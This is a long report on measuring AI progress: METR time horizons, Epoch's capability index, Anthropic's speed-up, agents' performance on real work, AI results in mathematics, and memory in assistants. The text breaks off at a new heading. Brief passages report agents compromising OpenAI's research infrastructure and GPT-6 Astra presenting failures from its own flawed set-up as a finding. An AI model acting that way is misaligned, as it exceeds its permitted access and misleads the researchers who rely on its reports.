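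METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and gave these rates of growth:

| Models released | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early models, with two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. So the choice of tasks alone can change the apparent pace by about a fifth.

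*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the record on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports an earlier trend of doubling every four months and continued exponential growth in some abilities. METR had earlier rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the record can't rule out a later ceiling.

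Two outside checks support METR's trend more than its individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects every task equally doesn't change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for an error that grows with task length, which could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

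Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying a task's length by ten doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimates that GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, one of about an hour, so the best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in those nine months. The fastest rate in the table comes from a fit that starts in 2024 and includes these easier gains without adjusting for them, so the 131-day figure is probably a safer guide.

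### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

Saturation affects METR's tests too. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and that β is 1. If it completes 14 of them, the formula gives a horizon of 37 hours. With 16 successes the horizon is 64 hours, and with 18 it is 144. Four more successes nearly quadruple the estimate, though success on some of those tasks might depend on luck or a badly worded instruction.

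METR has few tasks of this length. The January version had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because several experts have to spend days or weeks on the same task and some will fail.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she thought her forecast already looked much too cautious. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably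 measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. The model completed some tasks that no public model had managed. METR judged that the results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, but they were also consistent with a stronger one. If the time horizon doubled every four months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to nearly 60 hours by November, which is more than a working week. To measure such a long horizon well, METR would need many tasks that take people several weeks.

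### How small gains per step add up

Horizons can grow exponentially while scores on short tests level off. Suppose that every step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. For an overall success rate s, this gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 99% overall |
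|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also calculated that for task length to double repeatedly from a single step, success per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 points to one, so scores on short tests would flatten while task length kept doubling.

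The last column shows why a user may not notice the improvement. An agent that finishes a 693-step task half the time can handle only ten steps if the user wants it to be right 99% of the time. Both task lengths grow at the same rate, but the 99% length, which matters for unattended work, starts much lower.

Real agents don't meet either assumption exactly. A programming agent that runs tests can find a mistake and fix it. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%. Mistakes may also come in clusters, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiment.

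In one experiment, models received a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure lies in carrying out the steps. The models answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth even the best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, was more likely to be wrong than right. Its accuracy per turn must therefore have averaged about 95% or less. At a steady 99%, its chance of still being right would have taken about 69 turns to fall to one half. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than small ones, even when both started out nearly perfect.

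Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns in the context window so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the earlier turns contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, so a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models showed the effect too, and asking a model to check its answers only partly helped.

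Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. When given many words at once, models that answered directly could add up lists of no more than six words correctly at least 80% of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

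These models are from 2025. Leading models now routinely reason, so this simple kind of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them. In METR's June evaluation, Mythos 5 failed in other ways. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Better accuracy per step doesn't help an agent that is following the wrong plan. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

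### The speed-up in 2024

Progress on both records sped up in 2024, the year newspapers reported a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. In METR's data, it found a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024. The 90% figure is less certain than the recent pace because the early models have the widest error ranges, with GPT-3.5's running from 104 to 122.

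Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which tied the speed-up to reasoning models, also compared eight possible shapes for the trend by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. For ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress moved to a new steady pace in 2024 or has been speeding up ever since.

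The easy stretch that Fithian found may have exaggerated the change in METR's horizons, but ECI and the mathematics index also show the change, and they don't depend on task length. The general claim that ability grows more slowly per year is therefore wrong for the period that these records cover. The records mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL works best.

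### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The best evidence of a second speed-up comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's assessment of Anthropic from August to October 2026 used AECI scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the research group, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

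EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also used interviews and internal data to estimate that the pace had doubled overall, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

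The estimate depends partly on how the trend is fitted. dprkay refitted the published points assuming that Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a one-time jump, and found that the slope after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

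In nostalgebraist's rival explanation, each lab sped up once, when it scaled up RL for reasoning, and Anthropic was a year behind OpenAI. Some of METR's findings fit this. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and it warns that Anthropic's comparatively slow progress beforehand may have inflated the ratio. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a lab can shift compute from pretraining to RL without using more in total.

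Over the following year, a single switch to RL should make scores rise along a new straight line, whereas growing help from AI should keep making the line steeper. The AECI scores that came out with Anthropic's loss curve in December give mixed evidence. Anthropic's leading released models gained 9.5 points between June and November 2026, or about 23 a year. Its internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or about 42 a year, which is faster than a single switch in 2025 would predict, though that rate comes from only three models. nostalgebraist's account probably explains much of how the speed-up began, and METR's explains the autumn of 2026 better.

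Training towards the tests could also have raised the scores. METR mentions this risk, and it is greater for an index built mostly on a company's internal benchmarks, because the people who train the model can see which ones it fails. Training towards internal benchmarks can't explain all the gains, since Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 is also one of the top two models on the public ECI. But labs can train towards public benchmarks as well.

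### Work that a program cannot score

Automatic scoring is convenient for both benchmarks and RL, so benchmarks concentrate on the kind of work that training improves most. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study. Code can also pass every test and still be work a colleague would reject, and METR reports that agents' success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than using automatic checks.

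METR's November update therefore included tasks that need human graders. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Hong found that none of six models, including the two that lead ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

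These results show that ability is lower on such work, but not that it has stopped growing. METR's graders rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In an earlier comparison across several fields, METR found that time horizons differed greatly in length but grew at similar exponential rates. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to read each new piece of work and may change their standards as models improve, while a program can apply the same test to every model for years.

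## Observations of AI agents at work

Companies that use agents every day have records of what their staff asked for, including the awkward requests that benchmarks leave out, and how the work turned out. OpenAI and Google have both published such data about their own researchers. At both companies, the tasks that agents finish reliably are much shorter than expected from benchmark trends.

### What OpenAI and Google found among their own staff

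OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the use of coding agents in the company's research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure. Staff chose which tasks to give the agents. A separate agent classified the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so a success at OpenAI can mean less than a success on METR's test.

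Leaving out the uncertain cases could also change the success rate substantially. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the published success rate is 57%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%. The unclear cases probably include much of the work that has no written standards, so even these data over-represent work that is easy to check.

OpenAI published a second report with the same main title on 18 November. By then, agents were finishing 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

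OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of them a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, which they had overtaken only in June. Requests for help had fallen in one of the main technical support channels, which is good evidence because nobody was using the channel to measure AI. One team had stopped holding office hours because agents were so good at sorting out problems with internal systems.

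It is harder to tell how much faster the research is going. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. It had no comparison group of similar researchers working without agents, so it can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of more computing power. OpenAI's overall impression is that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but it expects progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. For example, if agents make half of a project ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

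Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although agents were automating some parts of the work. METR, by contrast, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The three companies may differ in how much agents speed up their work, but they also used different methods and chose what to publish. OpenAI had an incentive to report success, since it had promised an automated "research intern" by September and announced that it had met the goal. That makes the unflattering success rate of 46% more credible.

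### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the two companies' figures to argue that the best-known measures of AI progress are misleading. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the time horizon the companies' models should have on METR's tests at 80% success. These estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

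Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal figures, the benchmark estimate for each company's own model was a little over six hours.

The agents' 80% horizon is only twelve minutes, yet they finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Both results can be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Putting them into METR's formula gives a slope β of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If β is 1 on METR's own tests, a horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success corresponds to about 26 hours at 50%. The gap would then be about twelvefold at 50% success, compared with 33-fold at 80%.

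The agents' failures on short tasks may have little to do with length. People at work ask for things that can't be done, for example because a file is missing or the request rests on a mistake. METR's tasks are meant to be ones that a person can finish. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours on tasks that are possible, with β equal to 1, and that some share of the requests it receives are impossible:

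| Impossible requests | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 5 hours | 6 minutes |

The agent has the same ability in every row. The percentages are invented, but they show how sensitive the 80% figure is. Critics raised impossible tasks with Naam too. A good employee would report the problem or ask what the requester meant, so an agent that does the same shouldn't count as having failed.

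METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a job that METR would count as an hour might count as 20 minutes, which would make the internal horizon a third as long for the same ability. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation well beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, even at 50% success.

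Critics also suggested that ECI was the wrong measure and that Anthropic might simply be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Neither point seems to explain much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model an overall ECI of 166 but a software score of 164, compared with a software score of 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Recently, the record METR horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the record ECI. At that rate, using the software score would cut the estimated horizon by only about a quarter, and Anthropic's three-point lead would correspond to a horizon about 1.5 times as long.

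Differences in measurement could explain much of Naam's ratios but are unlikely to explain them fully. OpenAI's agents had human help with many of their longer tasks, which should have narrowed the gap, yet they finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

A shorter time horizon in real work than on benchmarks doesn't by itself mean slower growth. If the real-work horizon were always a 33rd of the benchmark one, it would be about five doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, it would reach any given length 20 months later but grow just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A widening gap would be a far more serious problem than a constant one for forecasts based on METR's chart.

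Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks changed. OpenAI found that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Suppose that in June, 17% of requests to the agent from the table are impossible, which gives it an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. By October, its horizon on possible tasks has doubled to 16 hours, but its users have become more ambitious and 19% of their requests are impossible. Despite this improvement, its measured 80% horizon falls to 12 minutes.

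The company also tightened security that summer after agents compromised its research infrastructure. From 7 August it restricted Astra, its strongest model, to higher-security research environments, which may have kept it out of some everyday work. Naam has good evidence that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks, but only weak evidence that they are improving more slowly in real work. OpenAI could test the second claim by saving a few hundred requests from early 2026 and giving them to each new model.

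### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly. The tasks fall into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and require the model to gather context and use tools. Epoch grades the result against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

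In that October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%. In November, Hong reported on six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 82%. None of the six met the standard for employees, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have about the same ECI, so the 17-point gap between their scores suggests that the index is a poor guide to which model will do better office work.

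A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Someone still has to find and fix each fault, which may partly explain why economic effects lag behind benchmark scores.

Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates this step and has already removed it from the test. Removing such tasks is sensible, but if Epoch drops each one once a model can do it, models will always appear to fail everything that is left. The number of tasks Epoch has dropped would be a better measure of progress.

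The faults have different causes. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, the model included too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. Experience at Epoch would probably help. The designer has seen colleagues reject cluttered drafts, and Patel complained that a model can't build on this sort of correction. But the model also failed to pick up a pattern from examples in its context window, which many designers could do on their first day.

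Another fault has much less to do with inexperience at the organisation. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher from any other institute would have suspected the set-up. Inexperience at the organisation also has much less to do with most of the faults in Hong's November study, where models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the key findings, and some knowledge of Epoch's readers might have helped with that.

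Models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a fault of general judgement, but it could also make learning on the job harder, because an agent that can't recognise the better of two charts can't improve its charts unless someone tells it what is wrong.

The contractor result is a rough way to separate the two causes. A contractor knows the trade but has spent less time inside the organisation, so a model that matches the contractor but falls short of the employee may be missing mostly local experience. However, Epoch's employees may just be better analysts, and the result covers only one kind of task.

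A reader's comment under the October article mentions the Remote Labor Index, a test made from 240 real freelance projects. The best agent automated 2.5% of them and GPT-5 automated 1.7%, though these results are for older models. Human freelancers also often know little about a client's organisation. In more than a third of the failures, the agent delivered incomplete or malformed work, which unfamiliarity with the client does not explain.

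### Open problems in mathematics

While agents were struggling with Epoch's charts, AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

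djbinder's ranking comes from the mathematical literature, so no AI company could choose problems that suited its model. Companies can do this in their own announcements. OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The success rate was therefore about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, and another 27% covered special cases.

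AI's successes in mathematics have spread quickly beyond the problems that seemed to suit it best. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on questions posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, and that researchers were asking what made those questions unusual. Two months later, OpenAI's results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, made up only 21% of those results. On djbinder's longer list of 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones.

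A failure rate of 91% matters little in mathematics if someone can easily recognise the successes. OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42% of its results. Mathematicians can check the others by reading them, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

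If a model wrote 4,000 research plans for Epoch, 372 of them excellent, and a senior researcher needed an hour to judge each plan, finding the excellent ones would take about two years of full-time work.

A reliable checker helps in training too, because it can score millions of attempts during RL at almost no cost per attempt. For a chart or a research plan, the developer has to pay people to judge each attempt or train a second model to imitate their judgement. If the second model also rates AI output above better human work, it will reward some of the faults that training should remove. Models can therefore improve faster at checkable work, even when that work is no easier for a person.

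Solving problems quickly doesn't necessarily produce economic value. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) said in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. He thought this was a poor reason to dismiss them, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical. But decisions about which ideas matter, and explanations of those ideas, can't be checked automatically, so part of mathematics has the same problem as Epoch's research plans.

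Two differences could explain why models do better at mathematics than at office work. A mathematical problem can be stated in full and requires no knowledge of any particular workplace, which would support Patel, but mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Work that has only one of these advantages helps separate the two explanations. OpenAI's inference code is fairly easy to check, since engineers can run it and measure its speed, but it belongs to a large private system, and agents failed at three-quarters of the complex tasks. Judging philosophical arguments requires no inside knowledge but can't be checked automatically, and METR found models worse than people at that as well. The need for inside knowledge and the difficulty of checking therefore both seem to hold models back, although complex inference code may also just be difficult. If agents fail at the inference code because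 they lack inside knowledge, an agent that has worked on it for three months and kept good notes should do clearly better than the same model on its first day.

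## How memory features in deployed products work

An agent can benefit from three months' work on a firm's code only if some information from that work is still available when its next session starts. The products people used in late 2026 almost always kept that information as text.

### What the assistants keep, and what users can change

ChatGPT draws on the widest range of material. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can use past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude keeps a set of topics and adds to it during chats. Google lets Gemini use past chats, instructions and whichever Google apps the user connects. Meta gives its chatbot, Meta AI, a list of details about the user. Meta also launched a personal agent,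 Muse, in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

The entries for Gemini and Meta AI describe the products as of March 2026.

| Product | What it keeps | What the user can see | How the user can change or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories and a summary drawn from past chats | Both, though the summary leaves things out | Edit or delete entries; copies may survive in chats, files and apps |
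| Claude | Short topic files, and past chats | Every file and chat | Edit or delete any file; deleting a chat leaves the files made from it |
| Gemini | Past chats, saved instructions, data from connected apps | The chats and instructions themselves | Change instructions, delete chats, disconnect apps |
| Meta AI | A list of details | The whole list | Delete a detail, then give the new one |
| Muse | Details from conversations | A log of everything it has done and plans to do | Tell it to forget something |

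Deleting a memory can take several steps because the same fact may be stored in more than one place. ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" button, but it doesn't delete the original chat or file. Google tells users to both delete the chat and disconnect the app, since Gemini might otherwise find the information in whichever one remains. Similarly, if a client changes its invoice format, an assistant can still find the old formatting rule in a remaining copy.

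No widely used general assistant is known to change its weights for an individual user. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all describe features that store and retrieve text, and none describes training a separate model for each person. Companies may use customers' chats to train later models, but everyone then gets the same weights. OpenAI, for example, may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns that setting off.

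### Facts added to the prompt

The simplest memory feature is a set of short notes. A model reads a conversation and writes down statements that may matter later, and software adds some of them to each new chat.

When ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, it saved facts mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that it forgot everything else and that many of the saved notes went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and writes its own account of the user. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported that this version kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat, based on an investigation by Johann Rehberger. OpenAI introduced a more capable version in June 2026.

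The model makes most decisions about what to keep, although users can ask it to save something. The company also sets limits. For example, Claude never saves financial account numbers, so it couldn't remember a client's bank details even if the bookkeeper asked. Claude now saves topics during the chat, but an older version that a few organisations still use updates its summary every 24 hours, so a correction made on Monday morning might be missing from a new chat that afternoon.

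The invoice assistant should note that this client wants the purchase-order number at the top and dates written with the day before the month. If the note leaves out which client asked, the assistant will apply the rule to everyone's invoices. If it records only that the user cares about invoice formatting, the note will be true but too vague to use.

Notes also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore and still gets them after flying home. The newer system can revise a note about a trip once the date has passed, but it has no such date for a change in a client's invoice format. The bookkeeper has to mention the change, and the system has to recognise that it replaces the earlier rule.

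The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that in OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, and its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions where the passage of time changes the right answer, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. The 2026 system still missed about one fact in six and more than one preference in four. OpenAI chose the test cases, so the rates for a firm's invoices could be different.

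### Passages found by searching old chats

A second mechanism keeps the original conversations and searches them when needed. In a common version, software splits these conversations into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the search request the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

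Claude offers such searches to paying users. An early version, which Willison examined, had one tool for finding conversations by content and another for fetching recent ones. The user can see each search in the chat, and Claude's answer links to the conversations it used.

The system keeps the full text, so nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. The record includes the bookkeeper's exact words and any reason given for the change. What the model later retrieves depends on whether it searches, what it searches for, and how the software ranks the results.

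On Friday the bookkeeper asks for an invoice. The model can already write one, and nothing in the request suggests that an earlier chat contains a special rule, so it may not search past chats. According to a tutorial from Anthropic, Claude is more likely to answer without searching when the user chooses a lower effort setting, which reduces the work the model does on each answer. ChatGPT doesn't search its history for every response either.

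Even if the model searches, it may miss the correction, because the firm may have hundreds of chats about invoices. The correction might have been a single line such as "no, the PO number goes at the top", which mentions neither the client nor the word "invoice". A search could easily rank it below longer chats about the same client. It could also return an old rule together with its replacement, because passages about the same subject are similar whatever their dates. Claude's searches also don't cross the boundary of a project, which is a workspace with its own files and chats. If Monday's chat was inside a project and Friday's is outside it, the search won't find the correction.

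The success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose the model searches in 80% of the cases where it should, the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model then applies it correctly 95% of the time. The model will correctly apply the correction to only about 68% of the invoices that need it.

### Files that the agent writes and rereads

Coding agents rely more on files, which can hold longer instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file for Claude Code, which otherwise starts every session with an empty context window. People write the first kind, called CLAUDE.md, to set rules for a project or a whole organisation. Claude Code writes the second kind itself, based on the user's corrections and what it discovers while working, such as which command builds the program.

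OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, divides things up in a similar way. OpenAI's *Customization* lists an instruction file called AGENTS.md, memories from earlier work, and skills, which are files that describe a repeatable procedure. The memories are off by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memory Internals*, traced how Codex makes them:

1. A small model reads the record of each finished session and extracts notes and a short recap.
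2. A second agent merges the notes from many sessions into a handbook, with a brief summary of what it contains.
3. Software adds the summary to every later prompt, while the handbook stays on disk for the agent to search.

Codex waits until a session has been idle for some time before starting on this, so that it doesn't summarise unfinished work.

The bookkeeper can now add the client's format to the instruction file or let the agent write it in its own notes. For a firm with many clients, a skill file on preparing invoices, with an entry for each client, would probably work best, and it would be much like the document a new office assistant might get.

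These files fail differently, by outgrowing the space allotted to them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes at the start of a session. If each client takes up four lines, the notes for 50 clients reach the line limit. The rule for the fifty-first stays on disk and helps only if the agent opens the rest of the file. Codex also limits project instructions, to 32 kilobytes by default. In a blog post on its design, Shi argues that this stops the instructions from using up the context window unnoticed.

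The model may also not follow a rule that is in its context window. Anthropic says that Claude takes both kinds of file into account as context but is not guaranteed to obey them. Developers who need certainty can add a small program that runs before the agent acts and blocks forbidden actions. For example, it could block any invoice to this client that lacks a purchase-order number on the first line. OpenAI's *Memories* similarly advises teams to put rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other shared documents, and to use memories only as a helpful extra.

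Notes that an agent writes for itself can also preserve its mistakes. If it wrongly concludes on Monday that every British client wants a particular format, it will read that conclusion again on Friday and have no reason to doubt it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one safeguard for developers who build their own agents. A log records which session each memory came from, and once someone notices an error, the developer can restore an earlier version.

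Separate products may not share their memory files. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that an August 2026 update combined the memory of Claude chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, but left out Claude Code. If the bookkeeper makes a correction in chat, Cowork can use it if it is running in the cloud. A colleague who has Claude Code generate invoices from a script would have to repeat the correction.

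### Summaries that replace a long history

The fourth mechanism, compaction, operates within a single long task. Before the agent's context window fills, a model summarizes the older material, and the software replaces that material with the summary. The agent then continues with more room but without the original text.

Some systems do this continuously. In one that Simen Svale describes on the blog of the software company Sanity, a background process keeps rewriting the agent's history so that it takes up about 40% to 60% of the context window. The full record stays in storage, and the agent can have a second agent search it for a missing detail. This greatly reduces the damage from a bad summary, as long as the first agent detects that something is missing.

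The model that writes the summary has to guess which details the rest of the task will need. Patel's coding agent undid his improvements because the summary had dropped the reason for them. Brightwave, a company that builds research agents, describes its running summary as lossy by design. Its agents use the summary for hunches and write a permanent memory only when they are convinced. The summariser is not allowed to drop any hunch that an agent is still following up.

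Suppose the bookkeeper gives the correction on Monday morning and then works through forty more invoices in the same session. By the afternoon, the summary might include only the fact that the user corrected the formats for several clients, not the rule itself. The next invoice to this client would then have the old format. If the summary does keep the rule, it helps only until the session ends, unless one of the other mechanisms saves it for Friday.

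The loss compounds when a long task needs many summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries. At 99% per summary, that chance is 90%. Microsoft's *Memora*, a paper about a research system, identifies a trade-off between keeping fine detail and keeping a growing memory organised. The system tries to avoid this trade-off by storing the full content and using a separate, lightweight index to find it, which brings back the risk of a failed search.

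### What fits in a note

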